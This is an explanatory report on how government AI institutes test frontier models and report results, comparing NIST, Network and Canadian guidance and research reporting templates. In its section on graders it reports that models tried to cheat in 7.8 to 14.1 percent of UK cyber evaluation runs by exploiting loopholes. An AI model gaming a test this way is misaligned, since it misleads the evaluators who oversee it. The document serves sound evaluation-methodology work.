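# Standardized reporting formats for government AI model evaluations

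## How a government institute tests a model and reports the result

Since 2023, some governments have set up public bodies to test the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of these bodies were first called "AI safety institutes", and "institute" is still the usual word for them. Institutes give a model a set of tasks, often to learn whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon, and they publish some of the results. The main result is usually a single number, such as the share of tasks the model solved. Whether readers can compare two institutes' numbers depends on how each institute ran its test and how much of that it documented.

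### The institutes and the Network

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in 2023. In about its first two years, it studied more than 30 "frontier" systems, the most advanced of their time.

Its American counterpart has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's web page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, presumably because an executive order tells the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the order keeps the existing legal definition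 of AI for now, so the center's subject has not changed. Most of its reports on individual models use the name CAISI.

The center is small and its position is unsettled. In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration was also planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. NIST is still producing guidance documents, however, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft that bears the center's new name.

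Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The other eight members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea and Singapore. The American center founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego, where the UK became coordinator. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a shift of focus towards the science of measurement. The members compare methods and look for common ground. They completed a first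 guidance document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Most testing of unreleased models depends on the developer's consent. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. NIST has tasked the American center, CAISI, with making voluntary agreements with developers. The White House's wider framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary, and officials had still not published its text in September 2026, a month after finalizing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its numerical parameters, and several of CAISI's published assessments concern Chinese open-weight models.

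### One test from start to finish

Suppose an institute wants to know how well a new model can break into computers. It has 100 tasks, called items. Each item is a small simulated system containing a planted flaw and a secret string of text that the model should be able to read only by exploiting the flaw. The 100 items and the rule for scoring them make up an evaluation. An institute testing a model's knowledge of biology might use written questions instead, but it would face most of the same choices.

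An institute first has to obtain the model, and the product name may not identify the exact version. Developers often keep training a model after naming it, and they save successive versions, called checkpoints. An institute that tests before release may receive an early checkpoint, while one that tests afterwards gets the version on sale at the time. The difference can be large. In UK AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier one. A report can state the exact version, the date of testing and the means of access, or only the product name.

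Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests and may add separate filters that block its answers. An institute tests with safeguards on to learn what an ordinary customer could get out of the product. Testing with them off or reduced shows what the model is able to do, which matters if an attacker bypasses them or steals the weights. UK AISI treats these as separate tests. It warned that its capability results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not necessarily reflect what the public could use, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The report should state which safeguards were active and how the institute scored refusals. If refusals count as failures, readers can't tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

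A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators connect it to software called a scaffold that lets it act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on an isolated computer and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The scaffold also controls which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can still see once the record grows long. UK AISI released Inspect, its own software for building such tests, in 2024. Each task opens with written instructions, called a prompt. Evaluators try different prompts, tools and settings until the model shows the level of ability they want to measure, a process called elicitation.

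An institute can measure either the best performance a model can give or its performance under expected real-world use. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the Network's discussions from February 2026, accepts either approach. An institute measuring best performance may spend weeks improving its scaffold, while one measuring expected use may deliberately keep a plain scaffold. A full report would describe the scaffold, the tools and the prompts, and state how much effort went into elicitation. It would also say whether the evaluators tuned their set-up on the same items that they later scored, since that inflates the result.

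The institute must also decide how long each attempt may run and how many attempts to make. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token costs money. A token budget caps the number a model may use on one attempt. For an agent, a model that works through a scaffold over many steps, the cap can determine whether it finishes. In the network-attack test above, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, but gave several older models only five attempts at that limit and 15 at 10 million tokens. Results also vary between attempts, so the score depends on the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. Some evaluators average over attempts, while others credit a model with an item if any attempt succeeds. Readers cannot work out the budget, the number of attempts or the rule from the score, but a report can state all three in one line.

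A grader decides which attempts count as correct. In the example, a short program can do this by checking whether the model submitted the secret string. Essays and research plans need a human expert or a second language model as the grader, and readers then need to know how often that grader agrees with people who understand the subject. The short program can also be fooled, because a model may find the string in a file the evaluators left accessible by mistake and never use the planted flaw. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI found cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of its cyber evaluation runs, depending on the model. Evaluators can look for cheating by reading the transcripts, which are the full records of what the model read, wrote and did during each attempt. Transcripts also reveal broken tasks and crashed tools,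 which make a model look weaker than it is. An institute can report who or what graded the answers, what share of the transcripts it examined, and what it did with the suspicious runs.

To average the scores, the institute has to decide whether to keep faulty items, whether to weight hard items more than easy ones, and whether the published score will cover all the items or a subset. Each decision can change the result. The institute should then estimate how much the result might have differed by chance, usually with a confidence interval. Shaded bands on charts do not always show confidence intervals. For example, in UK AISI's charts of the network attack, the band runs from the worst attempt to the best.

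Finally, the institute writes the report, choosing what to publish and which other models to show for comparison. A chart that places a new model next to last year's can lead readers to assume that both were tested under the same conditions. If the older model was tested with a smaller token budget or a weaker scaffold, some of the apparent progress is due to the evaluators' improved setup.

### Sixty percent and forty-five percent

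Suppose two institutes run this evaluation on nominally the same model and the same 100 items, and Institute A reports 60% while Institute B reports 45%. If A received a later checkpoint, the two models differ despite sharing a name. Even if the institutes tested identical copies, any one of the differences in the table would be enough to produce the whole gap. A newspaper could therefore be wrong to conclude from the scores that A had found a more dangerous model or that B had been careless.

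| Choice | Institute A (60%) | Institute B (45%) | Where the 15 points come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | On | The model refuses 15 tasks that it could have solved, and B counts refusals as failures |
| Scaffold | Has a tool for inspecting compiled programs | Has only a command line | The model cannot solve 15 of the tasks without the tool |
| Token budget | 10 million per attempt | 1 million per attempt | 15 of the solutions need more than 1 million tokens |
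| Attempts | Ten, and any success counts | One | The model solves some tasks only some of the time |
| Grading | A program checks the secret string | The same program, then people read the transcripts | The model got 15 strings by a loophole, and B strikes them out |
| Averaging | Drops 25 faulty tasks | Keeps all 100 | Both institutes see 45 successes, and 45 out of 75 is 60% |

To illustrate the row on attempts, suppose the model always solves 30 of the 100 tasks, solves another 30 half the time, and never solves the remaining 40. With one attempt per task, it should solve about 30 + 15 = 45. With ten attempts per task, its chance of failing all ten on any one of the middle group is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. It will almost certainly solve all 30 of them at least once, raising the score to 60.

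Chance could also produce the gap between the two scores if the test were smaller. With 20 tasks instead of 100, the scores would be 12 and 9 successes, and a difference of three is easy to get by luck when many of the outcomes are uncertain.

If the institutes differ over safeguards, tools, budgets or attempts, both figures may be sound answers to different questions. A's figure is closer to what a patient, well-equipped attacker could achieve, and B's is closer to what a casual user would see. A difference in grading, however, can make one figure worse than the other. If the model got 15 of the strings through a loophole, A's 60% is a poor measure of skill at breaking into computers, whatever the purpose of the test. Real evaluations will usually differ in several of these ways at once, and the effects can cancel, so two institutes that both report 50% may have found quite different things.

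### Who reads the results

A minister wants to know whether a model changes the danger to the public, how sure the institute is, and whether to act this month. A clear sentence is more useful to that reader than a list of settings, and the Network's members agree that policymakers should be able to follow the main findings. A regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a legal or agreed threshold needs more information, above all assurance that the institute tested the same version that is on sale, with the same safeguards.

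Developers mostly need details of the failures. If an institute finds a way past a model's safeguards, the company can fix the weakness only if it has the prompts and transcripts, which no one would want to publish. Other institutes need enough of the settings to repeat the test. Government buyers now read the results too, since NIST records an agreement under which CAISI supports AI evaluation in federal procurement. They need to know how the product as sold performs on ordinary work and what it costs, so a score from a test with the safeguards off and a limit of 100 million tokens doesn't help them much.

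One document can hardly serve all of these people equally well, but the facts about how the institute ran the test are the same for each of them. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". Have the institutes agreed on a format for reporting these facts? How do their published reports differ? What would a reader need before comparing one institute's 60% with another's 45%?

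## What official guidance asks evaluators to report

The institutes share principles for reporting an evaluation but have not agreed on a format. Four official texts from 2026, all advisory, set out these principles: a draft NIST issued in January, a consensus statement the Network published in February, a longer best practice document the Network completed in July, and a list of recommended disclosures from Canada's AI Safety Institute.

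### Who wrote the guidance, and for whom

NIST's draft, AI 800-2, is titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is an evaluation that people can run on many models, and it is automated if a program or another language model does the grading. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI systems, whether those organizations build, use or only assess the systems. NIST called the practices preliminary and took comments until 31 March 2026.

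No final version seems to exist yet. In July the Network still cited the text as an initial public draft, and NIST's list of AI news at the start of December included no successor. The list did include a newer NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers a different kind of test. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something compared with, for example, an internet search.

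The July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is written for third-party evaluators, meaning organizations that test models they did not build. Government institutes qualify, but the Network seems to have had newcomers mainly in mind. It chose automated evaluations partly because new evaluators would probably run them first, and it assumed these evaluators would use existing tests. The document also builds on the NIST draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for details, so the ten-member network's guidance depends partly on an American text that NIST may still change.

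The Canadian list has less standing because the other members have not adopted it as a joint rule. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes the Canadian institute's minimum list. AISI presented it in July as one of several posts by individual members, alongside a Singaporean post on testing whole AI systems and a French one on what to do when time and money are short.

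### What the Network agreed in February

The most concrete rule in the February consensus is that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they did for it. Suppose an institute spends three weeks improving its prompts and tools for a hacking test, then gives the same model a biology quiz with default settings. If the report describes the method for both in a single paragraph, readers may assume the quiz score is the best the model can do, when the model could do much better.

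The members also agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results and the analysis. To repeat Institute B's test from the earlier example, another team would need every setting, from the exact model version to the rule for scoring refusals. AISI's summary of the consensus does not list these settings, so evaluators have to work out for themselves what replication requires, and two careful institutes could reach different answers.

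The members were firmer about statistics and called uncertainty estimates critical. If evaluators use a result to support a claim about the real world, they should state their reasoning and doubts explicitly. They should also check the quality of their results, for instance by analyzing transcripts, even when resources are limited.

Vocabulary is a smaller obstacle, but it affects the rule on separate reporting. The Network uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks and "testing run" for everything an evaluator gives a model. It notes that others often call a single set a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise. An institute that uses the words this way could report five benchmarks together and believe it had followed the rule. NIST also invited commenters to suggest terms the field should standardize.

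### Records of how the model ran

The July document is much more specific. If Institute A had followed it when producing its 60% result, the institute would have recorded the model version, the company whose servers ran the model, and the exact state of the evaluation code. It would also have recorded the prompt templates, the scoring set-up and the inference settings, which control how a model produces its answers. These settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering.

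It matters whose servers ran the model because several companies can offer the same open-weight model and may run it differently. Some reduce the precision of its numerical parameters to save memory, or limit how much text it can take in at once. According to the Network, these differences can materially affect the model's capability. It advises evaluators to try the model on a few items first, compare the results with the developer's own scores or other published figures, and look for a fault if the numbers are far apart. This is sensible, but it could bring independent results closer to the developer's. Evaluators who look for errors only when they disagree with the company will correct more of the errors that make the model look weak than of those that make it look strong.

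The Network asks evaluators for a history of their elicitation work. Each time they change a prompt or setting, they should record what they changed, why, and what happened to the results. They should also record the settings they tried and dropped. An outsider could then see whether a low score followed many attempts to improve the set-up or none, which a description of the final prompt alone would not show.

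Evaluators should also document whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. If they tried to bypass the safeguards, they should record the methods and the effects. They should state how many attempts they made at each item and how they combined the results, such as by averaging, majority vote or pass@k, which counts an item as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds.

The evaluation itself needs a version number. The Network suggests a three-part number. The first part changes when evaluators redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. Institute A's decision to drop 25 faulty tasks would then show up as a new version, so readers would know that A and B had run slightly different tests.

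The Network does not expect evaluators to use identical settings to get answers from models, but they should always score those answers the same way for all the models they are comparing. They must hold the prompt and settings constant to find out whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another. They may need a different prompt for each model to find out what it can do at its best, because a badly chosen prompt reveals little about a model's ability. Two institutes can both follow this advice and still produce scores that should not be compared, so evaluators have to report the purpose of the test with the score.

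Most of these instructions are to "record" or "document" something. Only a few are to report it, and these cover the purpose of the evaluation, the reasoning effort, the statistical uncertainty, and any remarks by the model that show awareness of being tested. The Network hopes the records will let others judge whether a test was fair, which implies that someone outside the team will see them. But an institute could keep every record private, publish only a page with a chart, and reasonably claim to have followed the guidance.

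### Keeping the scored tasks apart

The Network calls tuning on the scored items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the items into three groups with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which evaluators study by hand to see how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they try out prompts and settings
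- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they leave alone until the tuning is over and then use for the reported score.

This protection makes the score less precise. If the institute scores the model on all 100 hacking tasks from the earlier example, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. If it sets aside 75 tasks for exploration and tuning and scores the model on the other 25, the interval for the same score is about 41% to 77%. An institute that splits its tasks properly can therefore report a wider interval than one that tunes and scores on the same 100, even though its score is more trustworthy.

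The Network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb. The absolute number of items available for tuning usually matters more, so evaluators with thousands of items can tune on a small share and keep the rest for the score. Hacking tasks are expensive to build, and an institute with only a few dozen will have too few for tuning, scoring or both. Evaluators should document the split and explain how they allocated the items, because two institutes that divide the same test differently will publish scores on different sets of tasks.

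### Uncertainty, shared data and qualified claims

NIST devoted a third of its draft to analysis and reporting, unlike the Network in its July document. That part contains three practices, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses in turn.

Practice 3.1 concerns statistical analysis. NIST identifies two sources of variation that add together: a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. In the earlier example, the model solved 30 of the 100 tasks only half the time. Repeating that test on the same tasks would typically move the score by about 3 points, while drawing 100 new tasks of the same kind would typically move it by about 5. NIST also warns that the analysis may leave out other influences, such as prompt format or the conditions in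 which the model works. According to NIST, the statistical models in a separate publication, AI 800-3, measure the uncertainty more precisely in many cases.

The Canadian institute uses a simpler example to argue that almost every evaluation should come with a confidence interval. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. For a model that answers 87 correctly, the same calculation gives an interval of about 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, and four extra correct answers are weak evidence that the second model is stronger.

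In Practice 3.2, on sharing details and data, NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each item as well as the overall score, and it lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Results for each item would settle many of the questions that arise when two scores disagree, and would do so better than any description of method. For example, a reader could remove the 25 faulty tasks from Institute B's results and arrive at Institute A's 60%.

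Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims, for example by writing "the model solved 45 of 100 simulated hacking tasks with a command line and a million tokens per attempt" instead of "the model can hack." Such detail may mean little to readers without technical training. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged NIST to acknowledge these readers, because evaluation results are increasingly used in regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting.

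The Princeton researchers' larger complaint was that the draft concentrates on accuracy, and average accuracy doesn't measure whether a model behaves consistently. Suppose two models each score 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30, so its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has a 70% chance of solving each task, so its users can't predict when it will fail. A single run can't distinguish the two models. If evaluators run each task five times, the first model still solves the same 70 tasks on every run, while the second solves only about 17 tasks all five times (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17).

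The researchers had evidence that the difference matters in practice. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They applied twelve measures of reliability, covering consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the models' ability to predict their own failures, and the severity of those failures. Agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but had trouble when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability hardly improved.

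The researchers asked NIST to require repeated runs. NIST's draft lets evaluators choose the number of attempts by weighing cost against uncertainty. The researchers also wanted reports to show how much each task's results varied between runs, and to avoid presenting a single run as proof that a model can do a task reliably.

This argument is persuasive for a company that wants to hand work over to an agent, but it applies less directly to much of what the institutes measure. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs only one success, so an unreliable model may be nearly as dangerous as a reliable one, and the best of many attempts may be the right figure to publish. An institute still needs repeated runs to estimate that figure. Repeated runs multiply the cost, and attempts at long hacking tasks can consume tens of millions of tokens.

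The researchers called their findings preliminary. One of their benchmarks, a simulated customer service desk, contained grading errors, so an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, the scores for predicting failure improved for almost every agent. Measuring reliability therefore requires cleaner tests than measuring accuracy does, and an institute would need to check its answer key before publishing reliability figures.

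NIST said when it opened the consultation that it did not plan to publish the comments, so any response to Princeton's would most likely appear as a change in the final text. The Network has moved partly toward Princeton's position. Its July document recommends several attempts at each item, suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and refers readers to the Princeton group's paper on agent reliability.

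### The grader and the evaluator's interests

When a language model does the grading, the Network wants evaluators to compare its grades with human judgments on a representative sample and to keep the logs of both the grader and the tested model. Evaluators might also use several graders and calculate how often the graders agree. The ISED post focuses on reporting which model and version did the grading, what prompt it received, what instructions any human graders had, and how extensively people audited the automated scores.

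A confidence interval does not account for consistent grading errors. The Canadian institute gives the example of a language model that counts how often another model refuses requests. If the grader regularly mistakes cautious answers for refusals, it will make the same mistake on every run, and adding questions or attempts will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Only a comparison with human judgments would expose the problem, so readers can't judge the risk if a report omits that comparison.

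The Canadian post also tells evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any other interest in the result. Neither of the Network's joint texts has an equivalent, which is surprising because these bodies mostly depend on companies' consent to test unreleased models. Governments may also have their own interests. According to NIST, the American center's duties include assessing adversaries' systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. These duties don't make its assessments of Chinese models wrong, but they give buyers in other countries good reason to want the center's mandate stated alongside the scores.

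### How the finished texts compare

The table leaves out NIST's unfinished draft and compares the other three texts. None of the three is binding, so the strongest possible entry is "advised".

| Fact about the test | Network consensus, February | Network best practice, July | Canadian post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| Model version | Absent, though replication would require it | Advised, with the provider and known details of how it serves the model | Advised, with settings |
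| Scaffold | Should be realistic; no advice on describing it | Left to other guidance | Absent by name; covers the "system" and its settings |
| Elicitation | Advised for each evaluation | Advised, with a record of every change | Partly: prompts and settings, but not the effort spent |
| Uncertainty | Advised | Advised | Advised, as a confidence interval in almost all cases |
| Grader | Absent | Advised, with a check against human judgments | Advised, with the grader's version, prompt and human audit |
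| Conflicts of interest | Absent | Absent | Advised |

Purpose and uncertainty are the only reporting items named in all three texts. The scaffold has the weakest coverage because of how the Network chose to limit its scope. Its July document excludes tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers to the NIST draft and other work for scaffold design. It also excludes attempts to bypass safeguards, assessments that rely on human experts, uplift studies, and the interpretation of results.

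Those exclusions leave out much of the institutes' best-known work. The hacking test in the earlier example and UK AISI's simulated network attack are both agent evaluations. The Network offers detailed advice on nearly every step up to the report for a multiple-choice chemistry test, but only general good practice and a reading list for the hacking test. The scaffold and the token budget used in the hacking test are among the settings most likely to make two institutes' scores differ. After members met in Seoul in July, AISI announced that they plan to work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

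The Canadian list is the broadest of the three and the least exact. It covers tests of any kind and includes details that the others omit, such as the date of the questions, which matters because the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" depends on when the question was written. But the institute also says that disclosure should be proportionate to the system's risks, and that evaluators should withhold material that could help an attacker or spoil a test. Two institutes could therefore follow the list conscientiously and produce reports of very different length and content.

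### Templates and the power to require them

A reporting template turns such advice into fields that an evaluator has to fill in. CAISI has produced one, and the ISED post links to it as an example of a tool that the Canadian institute expects more evaluators to use. Neither the February consensus nor the July document directs members to adopt it. Researchers outside government have also proposed templates, mainly for developers.

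In the February statement, AISI reported that participants in the San Diego discussions, including people from the AI industry, thought templates could be useful but could not agree on how flexible they should be, given the wide range of evaluations institutes might need. The Canadian institute has since added that an overly rigid approach could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

The variety of tests is a good argument against one long form. A chemistry quiz has no scaffold, and a hacking test, unlike an uplift study, has no human participants. Variety is a weaker argument against a short common core, because every test of a model has a version, a date, a scoring rule and a number of items. The worry about gaming also seems to apply more to standard tests than to standard reports. A developer can train a model to do well on a known set of questions, but it gains little from knowing that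 the evaluator must report the token budget. Even with a template, an institute could fill in every blank and tell readers very little, as companies do with some financial disclosures.

CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes a NIST draft in a related area, with practical templates for documenting AI models and datasets. The draft was open for comment until 16 September 2026 and is part of a pilot program that NIST hopes will speed up the writing of standards. NIST explains in the draft that the word "shall" defines what counts as conformity, so it applies only to people who choose to adopt the document and then claim to have followed it. A template for evaluation reports could work in the same way. An institute would be free to ignore it, but could not claim conformity if it left required fields empty.

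Developers face firmer duties in the European Union. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for companies that develop the most capable models. A company that signs the code agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, covering its risks and how the company assessed them. The Network notes that an appendix to the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result comes from the model's ability and not from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else could obtain the same result).

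These commitments apply to companies as model providers. Testing a model does not make a government institute its provider, so the Code places no reporting duty on UK AISI, on CAISI, or on the AI Office when it runs its own tests.

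## Reporting templates proposed by researchers, and how reports measure up

The institutes have not agreed on a detailed list of what to report, but researchers have proposed at least five formats for reporting AI evaluations since early 2025, not counting CAISI's template. Most are meant for AI companies, but an institute could use any of them. Researchers have also compared published reports with some of these lists, producing figures on which facts the reports leave out.

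### STREAM and its 28 criteria

The most detailed proposal covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also provide a three-page template for evaluators to fill in. The table lists the criteria by group and shortens some of the paper's examples of good answers, which describe fictional tests and a fictional AI model.

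| Group | What the report should state | Sample entry, condensed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The ability and the threat that the test concerns; the scores that would show the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer | A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting; a higher score calls for more testing |
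| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of items; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for a model as grader, which model, how it graded and whether anyone checked its grades | 48 questions with several parts each; three specialists regraded a random 10% of the answers, and their grades had a correlation of about 0.8 with the automated ones |
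| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the active safeguards and any attempts to bypass them; the prompts, tools, scaffold and limits | A near-final version without safeguards and the released version with them; up to 16,384 tokens per response; six researchers working for eight weeks |
| Performance (3) | The main scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions | A mean of 47.3% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%); a mean of 63.7% with extra scaffolding, higher limits and the best of five answers |
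| Baseline (5) | If people took the test, who they were, how they scored and in what conditions; if nobody did, the reason and another point of comparison | 15 specialists with doctorates averaged 62%, with eight hours and no help from AI |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk; the evidence that would have changed it; expected performance in the near future; the time available to study the results before release; any disagreements | The team had two weeks to discuss the results before the company decided on release |

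Suppose the sample scores all came from one test. The model would score 47% with the ordinary set-up, well below the specialists' 62%, but 64% with the strongest set-up, about level with them. A report that gave only the lower score would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

STREAM also covers the scaffold and the token budget, which official guidance mostly neglects. A report on an agent must describe the scaffold at least briefly, and to earn full credit, a report must give the maximum time or number of tokens. This first version applies only to chemistry and biology benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking tests.

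Anyone can grade a report against STREAM. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its fuller requirement. For example, it earns half a point for giving a confidence interval, and a full point if it also gives the number of runs and prints the figures clearly. Criteria that do not apply are not scored, so a multiple-choice test needs no entry on graders. Five people tried out a late draft of STREAM on two real reports, and McCaslin and colleagues used their comments to clarify the wording.

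The information has to be in the report itself. A company that uses a published test gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the test's original paper. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and get credit by including that body's confirmation in the report. An institute reporting on its own test would need a different body to confirm such details.

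STREAM measures how much a report discloses, so a high score is not evidence that the test was sound. Even if nobody checked an automated grader against human judgment, the report can earn full marks on that criterion if it discloses this and briefly explains why. This is reasonable, since readers then know about the weakness.

Full marks do not guarantee comparable figures either. The confidence interval in the sample entry is about as wide as the variation between the ten runs alone would make it, so it does not cover how the score might change with different questions. STREAM lets evaluators choose the measure of uncertainty, so one institute could publish an interval for repeated runs and another an interval for new questions, and both would earn the point.

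### Who ran the test, and what they planned

STREAM concentrates on the test and has little on the people who ran it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a format for that background, using 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card has six kinds of information:

- the evaluators' expertise and background
- what they evaluated and why
- how they did it
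- their access to the model, and the time, money and computing power they had
- who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

For all of these, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

This would help readers interpret the two scores from the earlier example. Suppose Institute B had the model for only three days and could use it only through the company's ordinary interface. Its audit card would include both facts, so readers could infer that 45% was probably a low estimate. The card should also state what would make the result out of date, such as further training, which would be useful whenever an institute tests an early checkpoint and the company releases a later one.

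Neither format fixes another weakness of reports written after an evaluation. If Institute A says it dropped 25 faulty tasks, readers still can't tell whether it set the rule for dropping tasks in advance or after seeing a disappointing score. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues borrow a solution from medicine and psychology, where researchers often register their plans before they collect data. Two members of the team work at the European Commission's AI Office.

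PREP-Eval has six phases. Evaluators set the goals, choose the methods and draw up a project plan, then collect the data, analyze them and write the conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, they deposit the plan in a repository that records the date. In the last step, they explain any departures from the plan and publish or file the final report next to it, so that readers can judge the report against the plan. The plan may stay private or go only to a review board, which matters for tests with dangerous content.

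Carro and colleagues warn that without such a plan, a fact sheet can cover up questionable practices and give "a false sense of quality". They are right about the danger, though a dishonest evaluator could run the test first and register the plan afterwards. They argue that public registration discourages this because outsiders may ask for changes to the plan. It is too early to know how well this works for AI. Five of their six worked examples apply the protocol to studies other researchers had already carried out, and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows a team registering a plan and then following it.

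### Short cards and machine-readable records

A format with 28 criteria takes time to fill in and to read. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a card of about one page, to appear wherever people download or buy the model. The card lists the languages and kinds of input that the evaluators tested. Each ability has a line with the benchmark, the scoring rule, the score without worked examples in the prompt, and the score under any other kind of prompt. Safety tests have their own lines, and the card has room for footnotes. The paper provides no grading scheme, but anyone can see which cells are empty.

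Their sample card describes OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The card has a column for scores without worked examples, so that readers can compare models on equal terms, but only three of the nine ability tests have such a score. The safety section has a single figure, 80.6, which averages six sets of questions, so readers can't tell whether the model did badly on any of them. The team found OLMo 2 comparatively easy to document, but still had to look up scoring rules in other papers and on benchmark websites.

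An EvalCard would explain little of the gap between Institute A's 60% and Institute B's 45%. If A counted a task as passed when any of ten attempts succeeded, the card would show that under the scoring rule. But it has no fields for safeguards, scaffold, token budget or statistical uncertainty, so those would appear only if someone added a footnote.

All the formats so far are for people to read. A machine-readable record stores the same kinds of facts under fixed labels, such as "temperature" or "max_tokens" (the limit on answer length), so that software can search and compare thousands of results. Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, provides a shared set of labels, called a schema, and a public collection of results that use it. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to EvalCards) combines this collection with information about benchmarks and models. Software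 fills in the cards from existing sources, because evaluators have seldom been willing to complete another form.

The software first has to establish what a score refers to. Take the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark. Evaluation Cards replace the word "MATH" with a path of five levels:

1. Family: MATH, a group of related tests.
2. Composite: Artificial Analysis, a collection that presents results from several benchmarks together.
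3. Benchmark: MATH-500, the particular test.
4. Split: advanced mathematics, one part of that test.
5. Metric: accuracy, the rule that turns answers into a score.

The 0.994 is therefore the model's accuracy on one part of one version of MATH. If another laboratory reports 0.95 "on MATH" but its path ends differently, the two figures measure different things, and the gap between them may not reflect a difference in ability. The software also matches the different names that sources use for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

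The path identifies the test but not its set-up, so each card includes four further checks. The first checks for the settings needed to rerun the test. The second measures how much of the documentation exists, and the third records whether the developer or an outsider reported the result. The fourth compares scores from different sources for the same model and path, flags differences above 5%, and lists the settings that differ. Specialists can see the individual fields, and policymakers can use a plainer view.

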